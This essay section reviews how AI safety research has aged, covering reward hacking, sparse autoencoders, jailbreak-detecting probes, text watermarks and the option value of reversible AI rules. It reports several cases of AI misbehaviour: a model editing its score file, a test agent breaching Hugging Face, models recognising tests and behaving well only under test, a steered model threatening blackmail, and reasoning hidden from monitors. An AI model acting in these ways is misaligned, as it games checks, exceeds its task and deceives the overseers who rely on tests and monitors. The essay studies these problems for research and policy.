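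The sixth topic was how a system can trust a successor more intelligent than itself. This has become a practical concern because AI systems now help to build later ones. The 2014 approach was to look for proofs, but Kurt Gödel had shown that a consistent logical system of the relevant kind can't prove its own consistency. A program that relies on such proofs therefore has trouble verifying a successor that reasons the same way. Developers still face the question, but they check new models mainly with tests instead of proofs.

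Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, picked problems that researchers could study in experiments with the machine learning of the day. They illustrated all five with an office cleaning robot:

- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the faster way to clean.
- Reward hacking: it covers up a mess so that it no longer sees one.
- Scalable oversight: it can't ask people about every object it might throw away.
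- Safe exploration: it tries out a wet mop on an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: it takes habits from the office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

These problems are easy to recognise in recent systems. In a pre-release audit, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that held the score, which is reward hacking in almost the same form as the 2016 example. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that detectors trained on short prompts failed on long ones, a case of distributional shift. Developers turned to AI ratings partly because human oversight is hard to scale. The agent that breached Hugging Face from inside an OpenAI test did harm outside its task before it was released. This fits the problem of side effects fairly well, and safe exploration less closely,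 because safe exploration concerns systems that learn by trial and error.

Casper's claim fits about half of the 2014 agenda and rather little of the 2016 one. He could reply that categories as broad as distributional shift would fit almost any failure, and that both agendas leave out deliberate misuse, which Kramár and colleagues were trying to detect. Amodei and colleagues had limited themselves to accidents. These objections are reasonable, but reward hacking was a specific prediction that came true.

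His claim is more convincing if it is about solutions. To prevent side effects, Amodei and colleagues considered penalizing a robot by d(sᵢ, s₀), the distance between the current state of its environment and the starting state. They noted that the robot would then also try to stop everyone else from changing anything. A better version compares the current state with what would have happened if the robot had stood still. Either penalty needs a description of the whole environment and a way to measure distances between its states. A programmer can supply both for a simulated room, but nobody knows how to supply them for an assistant that sends emails and edits software.

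*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned several of these problems into small games on a grid. Two learning algorithms learned to earn the visible reward but, as expected, failed the games in which that reward differed from what the designer wanted. The researchers hoped that later versions would become a standard test suite for safety. The distinction between the visible reward and the designer's aim still applies, but success in these games is weak evidence of how a model that writes software will behave.

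The two agendas suggest a trade-off between lasting relevance and immediate use. Soares and Fallenstein assumed as little as possible about future systems, so their questions still apply when designs change, but they gave developers few tools. Amodei and colleagues stayed close to the methods of 2016, which made their proposals easier to try but also meant they became outdated sooner.

### What each technique takes for granted

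The table compares particular techniques and tests. Its last column describes only what outsiders can see.

| Technique | Assumption | What changed | Standing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | People behave consistently enough for a program to infer their goals by watching them | Developers trained models on text and then on judgements of their answers | No prominent role in published accounts of chatbot training |
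| Reward models from human ratings | People can tell which answer is better, at an affordable cost | Answers became harder to judge, and AI ratings became cheap | In use alongside AI ratings and tasks that a computer can check |
| Sparse autoencoders | Training can break a network's activity down into separate, understandable concepts | Simpler methods did better on practical tasks | A tool for exploration that researchers still study |
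| Alignment tests | A model behaves the same way in a test as in real use | Models became better at recognising tests | In use, but a good score may mislead |
| Time-horizon tests | The suite has enough tasks that models fail | Models began to complete the longest tasks | Unreliable above 16 hours |
| Reading a model's written reasoning | The model writes down the reasoning that determines what it does | Models can do some reasoning without writing it down | Less reliable in at least one leading model |

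Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would make an observed behaviour the best choice. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour. If every outcome earns zero, for example, any behaviour is optimal. Researchers therefore have to add assumptions about how rational people are. In the cooperative version, a person and a machine work together towards the person's goals, and researchers hoped to use this to stop a machine from blocking its own shutdown. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues thought practical systems of this kind were still a long way off.

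Inverse reinforcement learning also works poorly when people can't demonstrate what they want, whereas preference learning only needs them to choose between a model's attempts. It lost ground without being refuted, because developers found preference learning easier to apply to language models. Its central idea, that a machine should learn people's goals, is still in use.

Human ratings are becoming less useful more slowly. A rater can choose between two short clips of a simulated robot in seconds, but may need hours to find the flaw in a long program, and may miss it. Ratings still work for tone or helpfulness, so developers have good reason to keep using them for those purposes.

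### DeepMind's tests of sparse autoencoders

The best-documented case is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), because researchers who had invested heavily in it published evidence against it. An SAE is a small network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. At each point in a text, this activity is a long list of numbers, x. The SAE converts x into an even longer list, f(x), in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild x from f(x). One common kind of training minimises

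‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

Here x̂ is the reconstruction of x, ‖f(x)‖₀ is the number of nonzero entries in f(x), and λ is the penalty for each additional one. Researchers hoped that each entry of f(x), called a latent, would correspond to one concept that people could understand.

Nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a language model to check sparse autoencoders (SAEs) against, so researchers mostly judged SAEs by how accurately they rebuilt the model's activations with a given number of latents. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on this work, and its members later wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they could have progressed much faster by measuring success on practical tasks.

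In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, published such a test. They reasoned that if SAEs would one day help with hard problems like detecting deception, they should already do something useful that simpler methods could not. The task was to detect whether a user's prompt had a harmful purpose from the internal activity of Gemma 2 9B, an openly available Google model. A prompt still counted as harmful if it contained a successful jailbreak, which is wording that gets a model to ignore its safety training.

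The training examples combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless ones from another. The team added four kinds of jailbreak to harmful requests and made some harmful-looking requests innocent, for example by asking the model only to count the words in them. The main test used different datasets, two new jailbreaks and new innocent variations, such as asking for the text in capital letters. There were 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for the main test.

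The baseline was a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each number in x by a learned weight, adds up the results, and flags the prompt if the total is high enough. The SAE probes worked similarly but could use only 1 to 50 latents. The team expected the linear probe to do better on familiar kinds of prompt. They thought the SAE probes might do better on unfamiliar ones, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

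A linear probe for harmful intent was nearly perfect on both new prompts of the kind it was trained on and an unfamiliar set. A probe using a single latent from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) could not fit even the training examples. With about 20 latents, an SAE probe fitted them and handled new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar set, where the team had hoped it would excel. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe that used the SAE's reconstruction of the model's activations, instead of the activations themselves, also did worse on unfamiliar prompts, which suggests that the SAE had discarded information about harmful intent.

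SAEs did help in one way, by revealing a flaw in the training data. Of the latents that best separated the two training datasets, one seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The team corrected the data before the main comparison. This also helped the linear probe, so the result may be slightly unfair to SAEs.

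*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025), a parallel study, reached a similar conclusion on a much wider range of datasets. SAE probes sometimes won on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of ordinary classifiers brought no consistent improvement. Simple methods could also find flaws in datasets about as well as SAEs could. After these and other disappointing results, the DeepMind team deprioritised basic SAE research and suggested that the field had invested too much in it. The team still expected SAEs to be helpful for investigating puzzling behaviour.

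Marks, another interpretability researcher, disputed what the experiment had tested. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce better classifiers, because a classifier that uses fewer concepts won't necessarily perform better on new data. Another commenter added that a linear probe is close to the ideal tool for finding a concept that people have defined and labelled. An SAE might have found the model's own, slightly different concept, which would be more useful for predicting what the model will do.

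A DeepMind researcher answered that the decision was based on many failures, and that a small gap would have been acceptable but a large one was a bad sign. Marks accepted that anyone who had hoped for a complete and accurate account of a network's computations should now be much less optimistic. The experiment can't settle whether SAEs find real concepts, but it is good evidence about whether they were worth so much effort for this kind of monitoring.

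This experiment tested a doubtful assumption about SAEs that had gone unchecked for too long. SAEs did not strictly become obsolete, because nobody had replaced the model they were trained on. Changes in models have also added to the difficulty. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that most existing interpretability techniques struggle with the behaviour that now matters most, which involves large models, long written reasoning and tasks with many steps.

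### What carried over into 2026

Probes served as a baseline for testing another technique, but turned out to be more useful than that technique. In January 2026 Kramár and colleagues described developing probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed monitors that Google now runs on Gemini, its main AI model. A probe adds little to the cost of running the model because it reuses activity the model already produces, whereas checking every prompt with a second large model could double that cost.

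Linear probes needed much more work. A harmful request can take up a few words of a very long prompt, so averaging over the whole text dilutes the signal. One new design uses the highest score at any point instead. Several built on the attention probe, which Kantamneni and colleagues had introduced in their work on SAEs. This probe learns which parts of a text to weigh most heavily. The team also passed uncertain cases to a language model. The combination missed fewer attacks than the language model alone and used that model for less than 10% of prompts. Attackers who adapt to the probes can still often get past them.

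SAE research has continued with a harder standard to meet, and researchers have also kept using the tests. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (October 2026) evaluates new SAEs on 113 tasks from Kantamneni et al. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether SAEs beat random baselines, which researchers could have checked before investing so much in them.

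The most ambitious interpretability work of 2026 keeps part of the theory behind SAEs. In July, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which finds words that a model is inclined to say at some point, even if it never says them. For each layer of the network, they calculated how a small change in the internal state there would affect the final state, from which the model chooses its next word. They averaged this effect over later positions in the text and over a thousand prompts:

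J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the state at the chosen layer. Multiplying h by J gives an approximate final state, which the model's output stage turns into a score for every word in its vocabulary. An older technique, the logit lens, is the same except that it leaves out J and reads h as if it were the final state. This assumes every layer represents information in the same way, so the logit lens gives meaningless results in many earlier layers.

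Like SAEs, it is based on the idea that a network's state is a sum of a few active directions out of many possible ones. But its directions come from the model's vocabulary, so researchers don't have to train a separate network to find them.

In one experiment, researchers asked Claude for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider" partway through the calculation, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. This replacement is stronger evidence than a readout alone because it shows that the pattern affected the answer.

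The lens covers only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. The evidence for it comes mainly from Anthropic's tests of its own models, though Anthropic has released code that others can use to check the method on open models. No one knows whether the lens will still work on the models of 2028.

### Tests that stop measuring

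An unchanged test can become obsolete when models change, and its scores may even improve. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. The tests relied on models behaving the same way whether or not they were being tested.

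Anthropic's researchers partly corrected for the model's awareness of being tested by finding a direction in the network's activity associated with it and subtracting that direction while the model ran. Misaligned behaviour rose from zero to about 8%. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite the effort put into them. In a separate experiment with the Jacobian lens, researchers removed patterns such as "fake" and "fictional" from the same model, which then sometimes threatened blackmail in a scenario where it had never done so before. Both results show that the original score of zero made the model look better than it was, but neither gives the true rate of misbehaviour in ordinary use, since changing a network's activity can have other effects.

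Monitoring a model's written reasoning has a similar weakness. Developers can check the reasoning that many models write before answering for signs of a harmful plan, but this works only while the text contains the reasoning that matters. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that such monitoring had become less reliable in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. Anthropic's experiments with Claude show that a model can reason without writing the steps down. Claude worked out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting, and the lens showed "nine" and then "seven", neither of which appeared in the output. These experiments used a different company's model, so they can't explain why monitoring became less reliable in Astra.

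METR's time-horizon suite became less useful for a simpler reason. The models got too good for it. METR estimates how long a task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, can be before a model fails half the time. In simplified form, the chance that a model with horizon h completes a task of length t is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the chance is 50%. To estimate h well, METR needs enough tasks of about that length, including some that the model fails.

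Suppose, with invented numbers, that β is 1 and the longest tasks in a suite take 16 hours. A model with a horizon of 32 hours would complete 67% of them, and one with a horizon of 64 hours would complete 80%. With only ten such tasks, the expected difference is about one success, so luck could easily hide a doubling of the horizon. METR accordingly warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour in METR's January 2026 figures. METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and could say only that its horizon was at least 16 hours.

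METR's way of measuring still makes sense, and new tasks could extend the scale. But someone has to establish how long each task would take a skilled person, which becomes expensive when tasks take several weeks. A test suite therefore needs regular updates, much like a compute threshold in a law, though METR can replace a task without new legislation.

### Which results transfer best

Concepts seem to last longest, probably because they depend least on the details of any particular system. People still apply the concepts of reward hacking and corrigibility to systems that nobody had designed when researchers first wrote about those concepts. But because concepts are so general, they don't prevent anything by themselves. A developer who knows what reward hacking is still has to find a way to stop it.

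Experimental methods also carry over well to new models. Researchers can compare a new technique with a simple baseline, or test a detector on attacks that were not in its training data, whatever kind of model they are studying. They should also still be able to train a model to have a hidden goal and see whether investigators can find it. Anthropic used such models to check the Jacobian lens. In one trained to sabotage code, the lens showed words like "secretly" and "fraud" even on ordinary programming requests.

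The products of a technique tend to become outdated fastest. An SAE trained on one network can't simply be moved to another, and DeepMind had to retrain its SAEs even to suit chat conversations with the same model. In five years, a released set of SAEs will be much less useful than the knowledge of how to test them.

Negative findings can last a long time if they come with an explanation. Amodei and colleagues considered limiting an agent's "empowerment", which measures how much information its possible actions carry about its future surroundings. They noted that a button that cuts power to a million homes would count as only one bit, because the agent can only press it or not. That objection holds for any AI system. The finding that SAE probes do worse than linear ones is less secure, because it depends on how people train SAEs. Smith and colleagues said they could not easily tell fundamental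 flaws from fixable ones, and pointed to a newer design that had already reduced some of the problems.

Defenders of technical research can argue that even obsolete work trains people and saves others from repeating mistakes. DeepMind's experience supports them. Four of the eight people who published the negative SAE results were among the seven who published the Gemini work ten months later. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes interpretability skills, such as working with a model's internal activity and designing careful experiments, as valuable on other safety problems.

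But the same people would also have learned something from a more successful project, so only what they learned beyond that counts in favour of the obsolete one. Ruling out an approach is most useful when researchers do it early and tell others. The DeepMind team thinks it learned little about its main question in the first six months of its SAE work, and far more once it turned to practical tasks. It published its results as informal notes because it did not think they would make a good paper. A team less interested in helping its competitors might not have published them at all.

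## Technical results that were never put to use

Google now runs linear probes on Gemini, but many safety techniques are never used on deployed models, even when they are public and suit current models. These techniques remain available, but they don't reduce risk unless developers use them.

A developer may leave a method unused because it doesn't work well enough. The method then needs more research, since a law would only force people to use a bad tool. Or the situation the method was made for may not have come up yet, in which case waiting does little harm. The case for policy rests on methods that work but cost the developer more than they bring in, usually because other people get the benefit. A law can make every competitor bear that cost. These reasons are often mixed, and a company that doesn't want to pay can say the method isn't ready.

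### How a text watermark works

Text watermarking is a good test because companies left it unused for years before a law required it. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a probability, and a random number determines which one it picks. A watermark hides a pattern in these choices.

In a scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the software uses the preceding text to pick out part of the vocabulary, the "green list", and makes those tokens slightly more likely. The list changes at every step. Someone who can reconstruct the lists counts the green tokens in a text and, as *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) sets out, calculates

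z = (g − γm) / √(γ(1 − γ)m)

Here g is the number of green tokens, m is the length of the text in tokens, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. If γ is one half, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7. If the detector counts 140, z is about 5.7, and far fewer than one in a million unmarked texts would score that high. In a 40-token text with the same proportion of green tokens, z is only 2.5, and nearly 1 in 100 unmarked texts would score that high.

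Pushing harder towards green tokens makes the watermark more robust but the writing worse, according to *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024). Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text can largely avoid this problem. It draws several candidate tokens using the model's normal probabilities, then picks one through a knockout tournament decided by a secret key and the last few tokens. Averaged over all possible keys, each token wins as often as the model would have chosen it without the watermark.

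Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) traces this family of watermarking methods to a 2022 proposal by Scott Aaronson, then at OpenAI. These methods can only mark text where the model has a choice of words, so the mark is weaker in factual passages and computer code. For example, only one word fits after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia".

### The watermark OpenAI did not release

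In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had argued internally for about two years over a text watermark that had been ready for about a year. "It's just a matter of pressing a button," an insider said, as quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*. The tool was 99.9% effective, according to internal documents described in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has built a text watermarking method to detect ChatGPT-written content*. OpenAI and other companies had promised the White House in 2023 that they would develop ways to tell users when content came from AI, such as a watermark, the Columbia Journalism Review recalled. OpenAI kept that promise in a narrow sense by developing the tool.

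The company's public reasons were mostly about performance. OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) said that people could easily defeat the watermark by translating the text or having another model reword it. It also raised the concern that the watermark could stigmatize non-native English speakers who use AI as a writing aid. Even a 1% false positive rate would lead to many false accusations, since a university that checked 10,000 essays written without AI would wrongly flag about 100 of them.

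OpenAI's internal surveys suggest that it also had a commercial reason not to release a watermark. In April 2023 people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one, but nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't. Willison (2024), a software developer who quoted these figures on his blog, concluded that watermarking was ineffective and a competitive disadvantage. People often don't do what they say in surveys, so OpenAI might have lost far fewer users. But the company would have borne the whole loss, while teachers and readers would have received most of the benefit.

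Google added its text watermark, SynthID-Text, to its Gemini chatbots in 2024 without a law requiring it. Its researchers believed this was the first deployment of its kind at scale, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024). They compared user ratings of about 20 million marked and unmarked responses and found no significant difference in quality. In October 2024, Google released the method for anyone to use. So the drawbacks didn't deter every company, and rivals had access to the technique. Anthropic and OpenAI still waited until the EU required a mark.

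### What changed when the law applied

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, and companies that break the rule face heavy fines, according to *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* (Hamit, 2026).

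Anthropic has watermarked text from every Claude model launched since the August date, wherever people use it. OpenAI announced textGrain, its watermarking system, in October and turned it on in ChatGPT in November, according to a Le Monde report cited in Clubic's *L’UE impose un marquage pour les contenus générés par IA*. The system marks text from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex only for users in the EU. Customers elsewhere who build on OpenAI's models can turn on the watermark for some models, but it is off by default.

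OpenAI therefore applies the same technique to the same product in some regions but not others. It cited the EU's requirements as the reason, in posts quoted in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI To Add Invisible Watermarks To Text Generated By ChatGPT And Codex* (2026). Anthropic also cites the AI Act, and says it marks text worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the mark by region. This is strong evidence that the law caused the change, rather than a late improvement in the technique.

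California's rules had no such effect on text. They came into force the same week, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic is now watermarking Claude's text*, but the state's AI Transparency Act, as passed in 2024, requires hidden marks only in images, video and audio.

The performance problems OpenAI had cited were real, though, and the law hasn't removed them. With false positives held to 1%, textGrain's detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token ones, but in far fewer passages on subjects like mathematics. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (2026) reports that in a separate test on 400-token passages, replacing a tenth of the words with synonyms cut detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing a quarter cut it to 17%. A student could easily make those changes by hand. Watermarking also depends on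 the developer's cooperation, as Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* points out, and is hard to enforce on models that anyone can download and change.

Few people can check for the watermarks. OpenAI gives its detector only to researchers and expert organisations that it approves, and Anthropic was still preparing its own in August. Some users also see a drawback, since press officers who have Claude tidy up a release they wrote themselves could end up marking it as AI output, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). Anthropic responds that light proofreading changes too few words to leave much of a watermark.

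What the law requires depends partly on technical research. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Article 50* (2026) explains that providers must make their marks effective and robust only as far as is technically feasible, given the cost and the state of the art. If someone invents a cheap watermark that survives rewording, regulators can expect more from companies without new legislation.

### Quantilizers

A law would do little for a method designed for a situation that has not yet arisen. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer as a safer alternative to a maximizer, a machine that always looks for the plan with the highest score. The score only roughly measures what people want, so the top plan may be one that exploits an error in it.

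A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the probability that a person would choose each plan. It ranks the plans by score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random in proportion to the base probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans. Of these, 999 are harmless, with real values spread evenly from 0 to 100. The other plan has the highest score but does 1,000 points of damage. If q is 10%, the quantilizer picks from the top 100.

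| Who chooses | Chance of the harmful plan | Average real value |
|---|---|---|
| A person, as usual | 0.1% | About 49 |
| Quantilizer with q = 10% | 1% | About 84 |
| Maximizer | 100% | −1,000 |

A quantilizer can't make any plan more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so it can't raise the expected harm by more than that factor. This holds whatever the error in the score is, so designers don't have to find the error first, though they do need a base distribution in which disastrous plans are rare. The protection also weakens with repeated use. If the quantilizer in the example made 100 such choices in a row, it would have a 63% chance of picking a harmful plan at least once.

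*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt et al., 2017) tested quantilizers in small simulated worlds. No developer appears to have said publicly that a deployed system uses one. Developers do use a close relative, best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. This makes no answer more than n times as likely as before, a limit similar to a quantilizer's. Developers use best-of-n mainly to get better answers, and there is no clear sign that they took it from Taylor.

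Developers probably don't use quantilizers mainly because Taylor designed them for a machine that searches very hard through possible plans, and chatbots mostly don't choose their words that way. The need for them may be growing, since recent models such as Claude Opus 4.6 have engaged in reward hacking. Even then, developers may find the guarantee too weak for tasks with thousands of steps. Making quantilizers compulsory now wouldn't help, whether the problem is that they aren't needed yet or that they don't work well enough.

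### Seat belts before and after the law

The three-point seat belt is a clearer example of a method that worked but still needed a law. Nils Bohlin designed it at Volvo, which began fitting it in 1959 and let other carmakers use the patent. In 1967 Bohlin presented a study of 28,000 crashes in which no belted occupant had died at speeds below about 60 miles per hour, though unbelted occupants had died at all speeds. Most people didn't wear the belt, even though it took seconds to fasten and they were the ones it protected.

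| Place | When wearing became compulsory | Wearing rate before | Wearing rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victoria, Australia | December 1970, the first such law | Roughly a quarter of drivers | About three-quarters within a year |
| Britain, front seats | January 1983 | About 40% | Over 90% within months |
| United States | State by state, from December 1984 | About 14% | About 42% by 1987, with many states still without a law |

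American carmakers have had to fit seat belts in new cars since 1968, but for over fifteen years most drivers didn't wear them. Fitting the belts was not enough, though a law requiring people to wear them would have been useless without belts in the cars.

The laws don't account for all seat belt use today. New Hampshire still doesn't require adults to wear a belt, yet roughly three-quarters of people there do. Habits from neighbouring states and warning chimes in cars have probably helped. But habits change slowly, so they can't explain Britain's jump of 50 percentage points within months.

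A federal standard kept most new American cars of the 1974 model year from starting until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. Drivers hated it, and in October 1974 Congress barred regulators from requiring such a system.

Drivers needed a law to make them wear seat belts, even though the belts protected them. The argument for a law should be stronger when a company pays for a safeguard that mostly benefits strangers, as with watermarks. But it is much harder to check what a company's software is doing than whether a driver is wearing a belt.

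### Stopping without an announcement

A company can stop using a technical method as easily as it started. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, it published a new policy that anyone could compare with the old one. If a company switched off a text watermark, readers wouldn't notice, because marked and unmarked text look the same.

Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tested from the outside whether Claude Fable 5.1 was watermarked, as Anthropic says it is. The work adapted a test from *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024), in which a model copies a sentence and then chooses one of several words. If the model is watermarked, its choice should shift with the text just before the chosen word. Ten versions of the test detected no watermark.

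One possible explanation is that SynthID doesn't mark a token choice when the same preceding tokens have already occurred. If the software also counts tokens in the user's prompt, a test that gives the model text to copy would leave the copied text unmarked, which is where the tester looks for the mark. Desyatirikov showed this on an open model but could not tell whether Claude works that way.

A redesigned test found a shift on Fable and none on two Claude models that were presumably unmarked. Desyatirikov still called the result inconclusive, because Fable had refused 44% of the requests and the refusals were unevenly spread. An unmarked open model also shifted just as much. After Anthropic listed the two other Claude models as marked, one of them showed a similar shift. Someone who tested the same model regularly might therefore notice a change, but couldn't rely on it. A public detector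 would make this much easier, since anyone could check fresh output from the model.

There seems to be no documented case of a company secretly switching off a text watermark, though tests are so weak that outsiders could easily have missed one. The nearest documented case is OpenAI's withdrawal of a different tool, a classifier released in January 2023 that tried to recognise AI-written text without relying on a watermark. The classifier caught only 26% of such text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. OpenAI had good reason to withdraw it, given this poor performance, and did so quietly that July, disclosing the decision in a note added to the original announcement.

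The EU can now fine a company that stops marking text, if it finds out. But if legislators repealed Article 50, OpenAI would lose its stated reason for using textGrain in ChatGPT. When a company uses a technique only because a law requires it, the practice is no more durable than the law, even if the published research survives.

### Methods that companies want anyway

Supporters of technical work can reply that companies will adopt many safety methods without a law because the methods also improve their products. Preference learning, for example, spread through the industry because it made chatbots more useful. Researchers can choose to work on methods that are likely to improve products, or they can make an existing safeguard so cheap that companies have little reason to refuse it.

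This is good advice for choosing projects, but companies are also the most likely to develop such methods without outside help. Making a method easier to adopt doesn't always remove the main objection to it. SynthID-Text had no measurable effect on how users rated Gemini's answers, and Google released it for free. But OpenAI still faced the objection that some of its customers didn't want anyone to be able to detect their use of ChatGPT. Better engineering can't remove that objection, because detection is the purpose of a watermark.

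## When it is good that AI rules can be reversed

Reversing an AI rule is a loss only if the rule was a good one, but Premise 1 of the argument, that governments and companies can reverse policy gains, counts every reversal as a loss. Legislators have to write AI rules before anyone knows what later systems will do, so some rules will be mistakes. The EU may have corrected such a mistake when it postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems, since the technical standards that companies needed were late.

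### Deciding before the facts are in

Option value is the value of being able to change a decision after learning more. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out one version of it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). In their problem, a government must decide whether to develop a wild area. If it leaves the area alone now, it can still develop it later, but once it has cleared the land, it can't get the wilderness back. Arrow and Fisher showed that even if the government's best estimate today slightly favours development, it may do better to wait, because it can use what it learns in the meantime only if it hasn't yet cleared the land. This is true even if the government cares only about the average outcome.

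People can use this reasoning for or against an AI rule, depending on which step they think is irreversible. Those who fear that a model will escape human control want to delay its release, while those who fear that a strict law will permanently drive the industry abroad want to delay the law.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can steer it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, companies began selling CFCs in the 1930s, but scientists first warned that they could destroy ozone in 1974, when refrigerators and spray cans all over the world contained them.

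Collingridge thought some control was still possible, and he advised people to prefer decisions whose errors they could discover quickly and correct easily. He called such decisions corrigible, a word AI researchers later used for machines that let people correct them. An early rule that the government can easily repeal is one way to follow his advice.

### A rule with an uncertain benefit

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI rule costs 10 per period and could apply for two periods. There is a 20% chance that the risk it addresses is real. If so, the rule prevents a loss of 40 in each period, and otherwise it prevents nothing. The government learns whether the risk is real at the end of the first period.

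In the first period, the rule is worth 0.2 × 40 − 10 = −2 on average. A permanent rule is worth −2 again in the second period, because it applies whether or not the risk is real. If the government can repeal the rule, it keeps it only when the risk is real, so the second period is worth 0.2 × (40 − 10) = 6. A government that waits gets 0 in the first period, and it gets the same 6 in the second if it is certain to pass the rule when needed.

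| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent rule | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Reversible rule, repealed only if the risk is not real | −2 | 6 | 4 |
| Reversible rule, also wrongly repealed half the time when needed | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| Waiting, with a later rule certain if needed | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Waiting, with an even chance of a later rule if needed | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Here, the option to repeal makes the early rule worth 8 more than a permanent one, because repeal avoids a loss of 10 in the 80% of cases where the risk is not real.

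Waiting is better still, but only if the government is likely to act later. If its chance of passing a needed rule falls to two in three, waiting is worth 4, the same as the reversible rule. The early rule has a matching weakness, since opponents may repeal it even when it is needed. If k is the chance that a needed early rule stays in force and r is the chance that a government that waited would pass it in time, the early rule wins when

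−2 + 6k > 6r

This means k must exceed r by more than a third, which is plausible. In the close referendums that Freitas-Groff studied, policies that passed were still about 40 percentage points more likely to be in force a century later than those that failed, and the gap was wider in the early years.

But the same persistence weakens the case for the early rule, because unneeded laws also tend to stay in force. Suppose the rule has an 80% chance of remaining in force whatever the government learns. The second period is then worth 0.8 × (−2) = −1.6, and the total is −3.6, hardly better than for a permanent rule. A rule that ends at random has almost no option value. The benefit comes from repealing the rule when the evidence shows it is unnecessary and keeping it otherwise. The revocation of Executive Order 14110 is a poor example of this benefit, because Trump gave no sign of having learned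 that frontier models were safer than Biden had thought.

The harm may also be irreversible. If someone steals a model's weights or a company publishes them, a law passed afterwards can't recall the copies. If a harm that starts in the first period continues in the second whatever the government does, waiting has no value, and even the early rule that opponents might wrongly repeal is better than waiting.

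Whether waiting is better also depends on the size of the possible loss. Waiting is better in the table because the early rule costs 10 in the first period and saves only 8 on average. If the possible loss were above 50 per period instead of 40, the rule would save more than it costs in the first period, and waiting would be worse even with a later rule guaranteed. Anyone who thinks AI could cause human extinction will put the loss far higher than that. People who agree about option value can therefore still disagree about whether to regulate now.

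### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, recommend that governments avoid heavy rules on AI for now and prepare to regulate it well later. They think AI may change society as much as the industrial revolution did, perhaps within ten years, but that nobody can yet say what such systems will do. Because AI is so important militarily, governments will eventually have to oversee it, and they need years to become competent at that. Preparing now should therefore make later action more likely to succeed.

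The preparations include reports from developers to the government, independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, government testing of models, and better security against theft. Winter and Bullock also want governments to hire more experts than they currently need, and suggest a reserve corps of specialists from private companies for emergencies. They would have governments spend almost without limit on these measures, even if there were a 95% chance that the money for a given measure would be wasted. But they think companies should bear very little of the cost. By their account, the reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed under Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

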